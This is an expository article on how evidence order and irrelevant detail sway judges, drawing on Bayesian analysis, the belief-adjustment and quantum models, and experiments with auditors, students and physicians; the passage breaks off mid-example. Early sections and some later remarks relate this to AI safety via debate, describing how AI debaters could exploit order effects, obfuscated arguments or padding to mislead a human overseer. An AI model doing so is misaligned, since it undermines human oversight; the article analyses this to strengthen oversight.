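# Order, recency and dilution effects when adjudicators receive evidence piece by piece

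## Why the order of evidence should not change a verdict

An adjudicator, or judge, is a person or an AI model that hears evidence on a disputed question and gives a probability or a verdict. The evidence usually arrives piece by piece, and some of it is irrelevant. Presenting the same items in a different order often changes people's final judgement. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) ranks this among the oldest and most reliable findings in the study of human inference. Irrelevant items can also leave people less sure than they would be with only the relevant ones. A judge who followed the rules of probability would show neither effect.

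These effects matter most when two opposing sides choose what to tell a judge who cannot check the whole record, and when to tell it. In a trial, for example, a lawyer who tells no lies still decides which fact comes first, which comes last and how much harmless detail goes in between.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. If the record is too large for the human to read, the agents reveal small parts of it, and the scheme works only if those parts are genuine.

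Irving and colleagues noted that debate might fail if the judge's view swings to the other side with each new statement, even at the end. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts another problem, found in later work, called obfuscated arguments. A debater defending the wrong answer builds a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot rebut it briefly. True statements in a convenient sequence are enough to produce an order effect, even without a faulty argument.

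### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Take the question of whether someone forged a safety inspection report. The odds of forgery are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.50 and odds of 2 to a probability of 0.67. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is how many times more probable the item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then fits on one line:

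odds after the item = odds before the item × likelihood ratio of the item

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is positive when the judge leans towards the hypothesis and negative when the judge leans against it. An item's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good notes that the multiplying form of the rule occurs in a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and states the logarithmic form as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". When there are several independent items, the judge adds their weights, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same items therefore give the same final judgement in every order, a property called order-invariance.

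Suppose the judge starts at even odds and hears three independent facts about the report. The date beside the signature falls on a day when the inspector was abroad, which is four times as probable if the report is a forgery (likelihood ratio 4, weight +1.39). The paper matches the agency's own stock, which is half as probable under forgery (ratio 1/2, weight −0.69). The report runs to eleven pages, which is equally probable either way (ratio 1, weight 0). The final odds are 1 × 4 × 1/2 × 1 = 2. All six orders end at the same place, by different routes:

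| Order of items | Probability after one item | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| date, paper, length | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| date, length, paper | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| paper, date, length | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| paper, length, date | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| length, date, paper | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| length, paper, date | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The date raises the probability by 30 points when the judge hears it before the paper and by 33 when the judge hears it after, although its weight is 1.39 both times. An auditor who compared percentage-point changes item by item would therefore wrongly find an order effect in a perfect Bayesian. The auditor can safely compare final judgements or changes in log-odds instead.

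The principle also applies to questions with more than two possible answers. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, works through a survey of four bird species with counts in two successive years. The probability for crows starts at 0.33, rises to 0.39 after the earlier count and reaches 0.51 after the later one. Using the later count first also gives 0.51, and the final probabilities for the other three species are unchanged too, because the calculation does not use the order of the years.

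Philosophers state the same requirement without the arithmetic. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner says that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not influence what it is reasonable to believe on that evidence. The blog post *Evidence Order Bias* applies this principle to courts and says that the order in which the disputing parties present their evidence should not matter to a rational judge. It also offers a milder standard, better suited to real judges, that tolerates small random variations as long as beliefs do not on average depend on order in substantial and predictable ways. A debater can also exploit a dependence that is predictable.

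### When one item depends on another

The additions above assumed that the items were independent, but real items often depend on one another. Suppose two clerks, Ana and Ben, both say that the report reached the file a week late, and Ben heard Ana's account before giving his own. From memory alone, each clerk would say this with probability 0.8 if the report is a forgery and 0.2 if it is genuine, but half the time Ben just repeats Ana.

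Each clerk's statement, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. For the pair, the judge needs the probability that Ben agrees once Ana has spoken. Under forgery it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both statements together therefore have probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 under forgery and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 otherwise, a ratio of 6. If the court hears Ana before Ben, her statement multiplies the odds by 4 and his by only 1.5. If it hears Ben before Ana, his counts for 4 and hers for 1.5. The separate weights have changed places and the total has stayed at 6. In general, for any two items A and B:

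LR(A) × LR(B given A) = LR(A and B) = LR(B) × LR(A given B)

*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) recommends treating dependent experiments as a single, more complicated experiment with several results, which is what the middle term of that line represents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) notes that a perfect copy of an earlier message, the extreme case of dependence, should add nothing for an ideal receiver.

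A judge who overlooked Ben's eavesdropping would multiply 4 by 4 and reach odds of 16, a probability of 0.94 instead of the correct 0.86. This serious mistake would be the same in both orders, so a test for order effects would never catch it.

When items of evidence depend on each other, a judge can reach the same verdict in any order only by remembering the items and how they are connected. A judge who has heard Ben, and who remembers only the running odds of 4, cannot tell whether Ana's statement deserves a factor of 4 or of 1.5. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a human who can follow only three at a time. They argue that such a judge is still powerful in theory, because the debaters can reduce a dispute to steps that the judge can check locally, but they concede that people restricted in this way may judge worse.

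### Primacy, recency and dilution

A primacy effect occurs when earlier items weigh more in the final judgement than they would if they came later. A recency effect occurs when later items weigh more than they would if they came earlier. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes both as failures of Bayesian path independence, another name for order-invariance. The usual check is a swap test, which gives a judge the same material in two opposite orders and compares the judgements.

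*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* defines recency using a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues, in which the order of evidence changed physicians' estimates when it should not have. The experimenters asked 315 physicians how probable it was that a woman had an infection. The average estimate began at 0.67. When the history and physical examination came before the laboratory tests, it rose to 0.78 and then fell to 0.51. When the laboratory tests came first, it fell to 0.44 and then rose to 0.59.

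On a log-odds scale, those averages moved by −0.95 when the laboratory tests came early and by −1.23 when they came late. The total change was −0.67 in one order and −0.34 in the other. Any consistent set of beliefs about the two items would give the same total in both orders, so these estimates were inconsistent. The difference in the effect of the laboratory tests would not show this by itself, because a history and a laboratory result may well depend on each other, as Ana's and Ben's statements do.

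One number can describe much of this behaviour. The prior weight, written ω, is the fraction of the log-odds held so far that a judge carries forward when a new item arrives:

new log-odds = ω × old log-odds + weight of the new item

A Bayesian has ω = 1, while lower values produce recency and higher values produce primacy. A judge with ω = 0.5 who starts at even odds and hears about the forged report's date and then its paper ends at log odds of 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.69 ≈ 0, a probability of 0.50. If the same judge hears about the paper first, the log odds end at 1.04, a probability of 0.74. Kawada and Kellis estimated weights between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine language models that received a suggested answer to an arithmetic problem, so recency would be the expected failure in that setting.

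Dilution concerns irrelevant facts. A non-diagnostic item is a true statement with a likelihood ratio of 1, like the report's eleven pages, and it should leave the judgement unchanged. A dilution effect occurs when such items make a judgement less extreme than the diagnostic items alone would make it: the judge who should stay at 0.67 slips to 0.60 on learning the page count. (The weak evidence effect is a separate oddity, in which an item that mildly favours a hypothesis lowers belief in it.)

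An order-invariant judge can still suffer dilution. A judge who waits for all the evidence and then averages the weights, where a Bayesian would add them, gives the same answer in every order. But each uninformative fact a debater adds moves that answer towards 0.50, so a judge who passes a swap test can still be swayed by padding.

How often the judge reports a judgement also matters in practice. In step-by-step response, the judge states a judgement after each item, and in end-of-sequence response, the judge states one judgement after all the items. A Bayesian would give the same final answer in both modes, but people often don't. In the belief-adjustment model, published by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn in 1992, response mode is one predictor of which order effect will appear.

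Some rules for combining evidence, such as averaging opinions, give results that depend on order even when a flawless judge applies them. A judge at 0.4 who averages with a colleague at 0.8 and then with another at 0.2 moves to 0.6 and then back to 0.4. In the opposite order, the judge moves to 0.3 and then to 0.55. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) shows that requiring order-invariance favours multiplying opinions over averaging them, which here returns the judge to 0.4 in either order. However, multiplying treats each opinion as fresh evidence, so it counts a shared source twice.

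Order can also affect the verdict when an expert reports a new probability for a fact ("the signature is 70 per cent likely to be genuine") and the judge adopts it outright. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) points out that Jeffrey's rule, the standard rule for absorbing such reports, can give different results depending on their order. If two experts disagree about the same signature, the later probability replaces the earlier one. An expert who reports a likelihood ratio avoids this, because the judge can multiply ratios in any order.

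### When the order is itself evidence

Order-invariance applies when the same information arrives in a different sequence, but a new sequence sometimes carries new information, most plainly when it changes the meaning. Jacobs contrasts "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" with the same two sentences reversed. In the first order Bob seems kind, and in the second a reader may wonder whether his visit made her ill. A listener who assumes that events happened in the order they were told hears two different stories. Corrections work similarly. The order of "the count is 40" and "the count is now 55" matters when they are treated as instructions, because one makes the other obsolete. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* gives this as the kind of case where nobody should expect order to be irrelevant.

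In a live debate, a speaker can answer what an opponent has already said, so swapping the speaking slots changes the statements as well as their order. Irving and colleagues expected that, for this sort of reason, their game might favour whoever moves at a particular point. A different verdict after a swap does not by itself show that the judge is at fault. To isolate the judge, the tester has to keep the wording fixed and use statements that still make sense when rearranged.

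Order can itself be evidence when a speaker with a stake in the verdict chooses it. Suppose that debaters arguing for forgery open with the suspicious date 60 per cent of the time when the report is a forgery, but only 30 per cent of the time when it is genuine, because they then expect a good rebuttal and prefer to put the date in the middle. A judge who knows these habits can properly treat an opening with the date as further evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the odds in the forgery example from 2 to 4, a probability of 0.80. If the date comes later instead, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the probability falls to 0.53. This signal is easily lost, however, because debaters who learn that judges treat an early date as a sign of forgery will put it early whether or not the report is genuine.

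The order of evidence gives no reason to change a verdict when nobody with an interest in the outcome chose it. If a coin toss decided the order, each order is equally probable whether or not the report is a forgery, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A swap test is therefore easiest to interpret when the judge knows the order is random. A judge who believes an advocate arranged the material could defend a modest difference between the judgements under the two orders.

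People can defend any order effect as rational after the fact by treating the order itself as evidence. Suppose they judge a hypothesis more probable when A comes before B than when B comes before A. One can always say that they conditioned on the order as well as on A and B, and no law of probability forbids the two answers to differ. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, object that this merely redescribes the result unless someone specifies how probable each order is under each hypothesis. They add that experimenters typically set the order at random, so it carries no information.

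The physicians' final judgements of the probability of infection were 0.59 when the laboratory results came first and 0.51 when the history came first, or odds of 1.44 and 1.04. This difference can be justified if the laboratory-first order itself favours infection 1.38 times as strongly as the history-first order does. But if the physicians had erred in the opposite direction, a factor of 1/1.38 would have fitted their judgements equally well. Fitting the factor also gives no indication of what would happen with another patient or a third test.

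A Bayesian defence of order effects can make testable predictions only if it fixes its assumptions in advance. Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, try to do this for opinion polls, where 53 per cent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question came before one about Al Gore, and 59 per cent did when it came after. In their model, respondents discover a belief by reflecting on a question, then update on that discovery. Their formula implies that the answer to one question cannot affect the next if the respondent regards the two as independent, or starts out exactly undecided on the first. But the update multiplies the respondent's existing beliefs by the respondent's own probability for the answer, so it counts the same belief twice. An ideal judge who already knew that probability would learn nothing from stating it.

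## Predicting an order effect from the features of the task

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts, before any judgements are collected, whether a judge will show primacy, recency or no order effect. The prediction depends on whether the items of evidence all point the same way, how many there are, how complicated they are, and when the judge has to answer. The task's designer can often change some of these features.

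### How the model updates a belief

Belief in the model is a number between 0 and 1. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe a judge who anchors on the current belief and then adjusts it according to how strongly each new item supports or contradicts it. The adjustment follows one equation:

new belief = old belief + adjustment weight × (value of the item − reference point)

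*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains that an item's value is its strength when someone judges it on its own. A designer can therefore measure values in advance by asking people who have seen no other evidence to rate each item. An item raises belief if its value is above the reference point and lowers belief if its value is below it.

The adjustment weight depends on the belief the judge already holds:

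- For an item that lowers belief, the weight is the judge's sensitivity to contrary evidence × old belief.
- For an item that raises belief, the weight is the judge's sensitivity to supporting evidence × (1 − old belief).

Each sensitivity runs from 0, for a judge who ignores such evidence, to 1. The rule expresses Hogarth and Einhorn's contrast assumption. The larger the current belief, "the more it is discounted by negative information" and the less positive information increases it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*).

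Under the contrast assumption, the same unfavourable item counts for more when the judge is more confident, whereas a Bayesian would apply the same likelihood ratio at any starting belief. If the item has a value of −0.5, the reference point is 0 and the sensitivity is 1, the item halves the judge's current belief, so a judge at 0.5 falls to 0.25 and a judge at 0.9 falls to 0.45. For a Bayesian, the fall from 0.5 to 0.25 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which would lower a belief of 0.9 only to 0.75. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 would require a likelihood ratio of 1/11.

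### Evaluation, with a fixed reference point

In evaluation, the judge asks whether each item counts for or against a hypothesis, such as that someone forged the inspection report. The reference point stays fixed, normally at 0, and values run from −1 to 1. Researchers also call this the adding form of the model.

Suppose a judge with both sensitivities at 1 starts with a belief of 0.5 and hears a favourable item worth +0.5 and an unfavourable one worth −0.5. If the favourable item comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The unfavourable item then removes half of that higher belief, leaving 0.375. If the unfavourable item comes first, belief falls to 0.25, and the favourable item then closes half the distance to 1, raising belief to 0.625. In both cases the judge ends up leaning towards the item that came last, although the two items are equally strong.

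The effect vanishes when all the items point the same way. To see why, call 1 − belief the judge's doubt. With a sensitivity of 1, a favourable item of value a shrinks the doubt by a fixed proportion:

new doubt = old doubt × (1 − a)

After two favourable items with values a and b, the doubt is the starting doubt × (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is the same in either order. An unfavourable item of size d multiplies belief by (1 − d), so the order of a series of unfavourable items does not matter either. Different sensitivities only rescale a, b and d.

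A mixed series has no such protection, because favourable items multiply the doubt while unfavourable items multiply the belief. Working through both orders for one item of each kind gives:

belief with the favourable item last − belief with it first = a × d

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the difference between 0.625 and 0.375. The starting belief cancels out of the formula, so choosing judges who begin undecided does not reduce the gap. A designer can reduce it considerably by breaking strong items into small pieces and alternating the opposing ones.

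The reference point may be higher than 0. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* reports that McKenzie and colleagues, in 2002, allowed for a judge who counts an item as support only if it is sufficiently favourable. With a reference point of 0.2, a mildly favourable item worth 0.1 lowers a belief of 0.6 to 0.54. A series that looks uniformly favourable to the designer may then be mixed for the judge, so order can matter.

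### Estimation, with a moving reference point

In estimation, each item is a possible answer, and the judge moves towards it. Items take values from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the judge's current belief, so the same item can raise one judge's estimate and lower another's. This is the averaging form of the model, which *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* describes as better suited to tasks that involve something like a moving average.

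A hypothetical judge is estimating what share of an agency's reports are forged. The judge starts at 0.5 and hears from two investigators, whose samples suggest 0.8 and 0.6. With sensitivities of 1, if the judge hears 0.8 first, the estimate rises to 0.65 and then falls to about 0.62. In the opposite order, it rises to 0.55 and then to about 0.66. The later figure counts for more in each case, even though both figures are above the starting point.

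In a simplified model, a judge always moves the same fraction w of the way from the current estimate towards each new figure. After two figures, the earlier one has a weight of w × (1 − w) in the final estimate and the later one has a weight of w, so swapping them changes the estimate by w² times the difference between them. Estimation therefore produces recency whenever two items differ in value, but evaluation produces it only when they fall on opposite sides of the reference point.

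### Response mode, complexity and length

Everything so far assumes that the judge updates after each item. Under the model, a judge who gives only one judgement at the end may instead anchor on the first item and then make a single adjustment for everything that follows.

The direction of an order effect can depend on whether the judge updates after each item or averages everything after the first. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears four items, two worth +0.5 and two worth −0.5. If the judge averages and the favourable pair comes first, the first item raises belief to 0.75. The other three average about −0.17, which lowers it to 0.625. With the unfavourable pair first, the averaging judge ends at 0.375, so this is a primacy effect. A judge who updates after each item shows a recency effect, ending at 0.22 when the favourable pair comes first and at 0.78 when it comes last. The favourable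 side should therefore want to speak first to the judge who averages and last to the judge who updates after each item.

Complexity can erase the difference between the two response modes. Holding many complicated items in mind and combining them at the end is hard. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to save effort by updating item by item, even when nobody asks for intermediate judgements. This would produce recency in both modes.

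Hogarth and Einhorn expected a longer series to have the opposite effect, favouring the early items, because judges would become less sensitive to new evidence as the series went on. The drop in sensitivity has to be substantial to overcome contrast. In the two-item example, a judge who is two-thirds as sensitive to the later item as to the earlier one ends at 0.50 in both orders. A smaller drop still produces recency, and a larger one produces primacy.

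For a mixed series in evaluation, the predictions are:

| Series | Items | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency, because each item has most effect on a belief that the opposing side has just strengthened | Primacy, because the first item sets the anchor and the rest share one adjustment |
| Short | Complex | Recency, because contrast works in the same way | Recency, because the judge saves effort by updating item by item |
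| Long | Simple | A pull towards primacy, because sensitivity falls as items accumulate | Primacy, because the first item sets the anchor and attention to later items fades |
| Long | Complex | A pull towards primacy, because falling sensitivity works against contrast | A pull towards primacy, because the judge updates item by item with falling sensitivity |

The model's predictions are least definite for long series, because a tendency towards primacy may weaken recency without reversing it. If the items in a short series all point the same way and an evaluating judge answers after each one, the model predicts no order effect.

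The table is useful only if the designer can tell which row and column apply. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* provides a difficult example, a gambling game in which players decide, pump by pump, how far to inflate a balloon. The players could have been evaluating or estimating. They made a decision at every pump, but they could also have relied on an overall impression of earlier balloons or switched between strategies. Someone who chooses among these interpretations after seeing the results can explain almost any order effect, so the designer should write down the classification before running a swap test.

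### Early tests with auditors and students

Auditors were natural subjects for testing the model because they collect evidence about a company's accounts one piece at a time. In 1988, Ashton and Ashton found results consistent with an early version of the model, using simplified cases. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) used more realistic scenarios in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference in the first two experiments, one of which used only positive evidence and the other only negative. The third and fourth used mixed evidence, in sets of two or four pieces. Order mattered in both when auditors gave a judgement after each piece, but only in the fourth when they gave a single judgement at the end.

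These results support the model's sharpest prediction, that order matters for mixed evidence but not for consistent evidence. They are less informative about judgements given at the end, for which the table predicts primacy with simple material and recency with complex material. The third experiment found neither. The null results also warrant some caution. If the four experiments were equal in size, each had about 63 auditors, and dividing them between two orders and two response modes leaves about 16 in a group, too few to rule out a modest effect.

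Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) later challenged the distinction between consistent and mixed evidence in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. They gave people evaluation tasks, showing different orders to different people in some experiments and several orders to the same people in others. They found recency with inconsistent evidence, and more of it when the items differed more in subjective value, as the model predicts. But when the same people saw several orders, the difference in value was the main influence on the size of the effect even for consistent evidence.

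The evaluation form cannot produce this result if the reference point stays at 0, because two favourable items then only multiply the doubt, whichever comes first. The estimation form produces it easily, because the gap between the two orders grows with the distance between the items' values. People may have treated an evaluation task as an estimation task, judging a mildly favourable item against the strong one they had just heard. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* links a prior weight below 1 to recency, so the prior-weight model makes a similar prediction. Whatever the explanation, a designer should not assume that order is harmless just because all the evidence favours one side.

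In their 1993 study, Tubbs and colleagues also tried to eliminate the effect by training people to understand the task as fully as possible and assess the evidence better. The trained participants still showed significant recency, which counts against the idea that order effects come only from misunderstanding the instructions.

Practice with feedback did not remove the effect either. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) had 40 students operate a simulated naval radar. The students had two clues to whether an unknown approaching plane was friendly: whether it was flying on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as a commercial plane. Each clue was right 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the plane was friendly was 0.94 when both clues suggested it was, and 0.50 when they conflicted.

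Every student practised on 50 planes, deciding each time and then finding out whether the decision was right. The students learned most of these frequencies. They then rated a plane that was off the commercial route but claimed to be commercial, giving a judgement after each clue. They rated it as friendlier when its claim came last than when the route came last, although the correct answer was 0.50 in both orders. A similar recency effect appeared in their decisions during practice, but it was significant for only one of the two conflicting combinations.

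The students trusted the radio clue less than its record warranted, perhaps because a hostile pilot could lie. This distrust might make a rating too low, but it would not make the rating depend on the order of the clues. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reported three experiments using a similar task, also with planes, routes and identification. Order effects again persisted despite practice, and the results generally matched the model.

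Forgetting probably doesn't explain recency when people give a judgement after each item. Busemeyer and colleagues cite research by Hastie and Park that found no correlation between what people remembered and the order effects they showed in such tasks. Reminding the judge of the earlier evidence may therefore not be enough to reduce recency.

Results from accounting research more broadly are mixed. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed studies of auditing, tax and financial accounting that used the model, and complained that most examined one influence at a time and ignored possible interactions. This gap is serious because the table consists of interactions. For example, the predicted effect of response mode depends on complexity. A legal study casts further doubt on the model. Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect in end-of-sequence judgements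 of a criminal case, where the model predicts recency.

### The quantum inference model

Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a rival explanation, the quantum inference model, which borrows the mathematics of quantum theory without supposing that the brain is a quantum computer. In the belief-adjustment model, the judge moves along a single scale of belief, whereas in the quantum model the judge looks at the case from a different point of view for each kind of evidence. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* gives the example of a physician who can interpret a patient's history and laboratory results separately but does not know how all the combinations of the two behave. In the model, such pieces of evidence are called incompatible.

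The mathematics uses geometric projections, whose result can depend on their order. For example, projecting an east-pointing arrow of length 1 onto a north-east line gives an arrow of length 0.71, and projecting that arrow onto a north line gives one of length 0.5. If the original arrow is projected onto the north line first, the result has length 0, which leaves nothing to project onto the north-east line.

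For a criminal case, the model represents the judge's belief as an arrow in four dimensions. The dimensions stand for the four combinations of guilty or innocent with positive or negative evidence, and the squares of the arrow's four coordinates add up to 1. The judge then processes a prosecution followed by a defence in these steps:

1. The judge takes up the prosecutor's point of view, which rotates the coordinates. Stronger and weaker prosecutions have different angles of rotation.
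2. Because the prosecution's evidence is positive, the judge sets the two coordinates for negative evidence to zero and stretches the arrow back to length 1. The square of the remaining guilty coordinate is the new probability of guilt.
3. The judge rotates to the defence's point of view, sets the two coordinates for positive evidence to zero, stretches the arrow again and reads off the final probability.

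Reversing the order of the speakers changes the result, because rotating and then discarding coordinates differs from discarding and then rotating. The point of view taken last has the greatest influence, so the model predicts a recency effect. If the judge could consider all the evidence from one point of view, the model would need eight dimensions, one for each combination of verdict, prosecution evidence and defence evidence. It would then match Bayes' rule and show no order effects.

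Trueblood and Busemeyer compared the models using 291 undergraduates, who each read eight short cases of robbery, larceny or burglary. The students estimated the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's argument and after both. Each side's argument was either weak or strong. In one case, the strong prosecution was three sentences long and the weak defence was one. Busemeyer and colleagues report an average estimate of 0.459 before any evidence. All four comparisons between opposite orders showed significant recency effects, of 0.15 when both sides were strong and about 0.10 otherwise.

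They fitted the quantum model and the averaging form of the belief-adjustment model to these results, each with four adjustable parameters. The total squared error was 0.0704 for the averaging form and 0.0058 for the quantum model. The averaging form also made a qualitative mistake, predicting that a strong prosecution would leave the judge slightly surer of guilt after a strong defence than after a weak one.

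However, averaging was a poor choice for the comparison, because Hogarth and Einhorn prescribe the adding form for evaluation questions such as whether a defendant is guilty. Busemeyer and colleagues chose averaging because it better explains a different error, judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The adding form is easy to test on the same averages. When the strong prosecution came first, it raised belief from 0.459 to 0.805, closing 64 per cent of the distance to 1, so its value is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the weak prosecution, −0.15 for the weak defence and −0.39 for the strong defence. These four values then predict every final judgement with no further fitting. Each cell in the table gives the final probability of guilt when the prosecution came first, followed by the probability when the defence came first.

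| Prosecution and defence | Observed | Adding form | Averaging form | Quantum model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, weak | 0.52, 0.62 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.50, 0.64 |
| Weak, strong | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.57 | 0.41, 0.49 |
| Strong, weak | 0.69, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.76 |
| Strong, strong | 0.54, 0.69 | 0.49, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.70 |

The adding form's total squared error is about 0.008, close to the quantum model's and far below that of averaging. Its main error is making the order effect depend too heavily on argument strength. The predicted gap grows from 0.05 for two weak arguments to 0.25 for two strong ones, while the observed gap grows only from 0.10 to 0.15. For a designer who wants a rough forecast of step-by-step judgements, the formula a × d works nearly as well as the quantum model's four-dimensional rotation.

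The better argument for the quantum model is that it can represent evidence whose parts depend on one another, such as a witness who matters only because of what another witness said. The adding form cannot, because it gives an item the same value whatever accompanies it. Busemeyer and colleagues report that Trueblood and Busemeyer tested this difference in another experiment and that the results strongly favoured the quantum model.

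Sceptics suspect that the quantum model fits well because it is flexible. The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters, but four angles of rotation may be able to produce more patterns than four item values can. Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relative complexity of the two models is unknown. Moreira and de Barros argue that their Bayesian account of order effects in opinion polls needs fewer parameters than its quantum counterpart.

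For opinion polls, supporters of the quantum model can point to a precise prediction that Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived in advance and tested in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*: the share of people who give the same answer to both questions should stay the same when the order of the questions is reversed. The model has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit a different result. The Bayesian account of Moreira and de Barros does not have to satisfy this equality, so it is more permissive in this respect. But the prediction concerns the order of questions, and when the quantum model is applied to evidence, each kind of item still has its own fitted angle.

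A later version, *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference*, lets people's representations range from more quantum to more classical. Across three experiments, classical representations fit the data better as people became familiar with a task. Representations also varied with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The familiarity finding suggests that experienced adjudicators should show smaller order effects, but the students in the naval radar task still showed clear recency after 50 rounds of practice. A designer should therefore test experienced judges on the kind of case they will decide before relying on their experience.

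## Predicting what irrelevant facts do to a judgement

The two forms of the belief-adjustment model make different predictions about irrelevant facts. In the adding form, with the reference point at 0, a fact worth 0 causes no adjustment, so it should leave the judgement unchanged. In the averaging form, the same fact acts as an estimate of 0.5 and moves the judge's belief towards 0.5. A prior weight below 1 also predicts dilution, because each new item shrinks the judge's existing log-odds, even if the item adds nothing.

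### Students' grades and house plants

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and people made strong predictions about the student's grades. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that people softened these predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned facts that others had rated completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

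Tetlock and Boettger tested how having to justify a prediction affects it. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average, out of 4.0, of a student called Robert. Some learned only how long he studied. Others also read, for example, that he was cheerful, his friends thought him honest and he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Half of the undergraduates expected to discuss their impressions in a taped interview afterwards, while the experimenters told the rest that their answers were confidential.

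The experimenters counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80 per cent of a separate group rated it worthless for predicting grades. Another group confirmed that the facts did not suggest an average student, which would have been a legitimate reason for a moderate prediction. The experimenters also told the people making predictions that the information might not be useful, and that anyone with nothing useful to go on should predict 3.0, roughly the university average.

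In a second task, the students rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. The table shows how far the mean predictions were from 3.0 in the grades task and from 6 in the abuse task.

| Information | Grades, confidential | Grades, accountable | Abuse, confidential | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
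| With irrelevant facts added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contrary evidence added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With further support added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

In the grades task, irrelevant facts moved predictions 45 per cent of the way back to the average when students' answers were confidential and 82 per cent when students were accountable. In the abuse task, the figures were 38 and 82 per cent. Among accountable students, a few harmless details about Robert made predictions less extreme by almost as much as real evidence against them did.

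Caution alone doesn't explain this, because accountable students made slightly more extreme predictions than the others when they had only relevant facts, and clearly more extreme ones when they had extra support. Their written notes suggest that they worked too hard on the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

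Tetlock found in 1983 that accountability eliminated primacy effects in a legal task. Requiring judges to give reasons could remove this order effect but make dilution worse, which complicates the case for the requirement.

However, each average in the table comes from only 20 students, and a much larger experiment failed to find the basic effect. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, preregistered their study and gave 796 people a similar grade-prediction task. Adding irrelevant facts, including the student's cheerfulness, did not make the predictions less extreme. Because the experiment had so many more participants, its result deserves more weight than the earlier ones as a guide to grade predictions.

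Judgements of moral character do show dilution in large samples. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged the character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made both kinds of judgement less extreme, but the effect was more robust for bad behaviour. If the same holds in adjudication, irrelevant details will help an accused person more reliably than they will hurt someone with a good record.

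### Beads that cancel out

Nobody can say exactly how much 31 hours of study should raise a predicted grade, but the probability that beads were drawn from a particular box can be calculated. In *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013) consider a 1975 bead experiment by Shanteau one of the clearest demonstrations of dilution. Box A held 70 per cent white beads and 30 per cent red, and Box B held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each back before the next draw, and people estimated the probability that the beads came from Box A.

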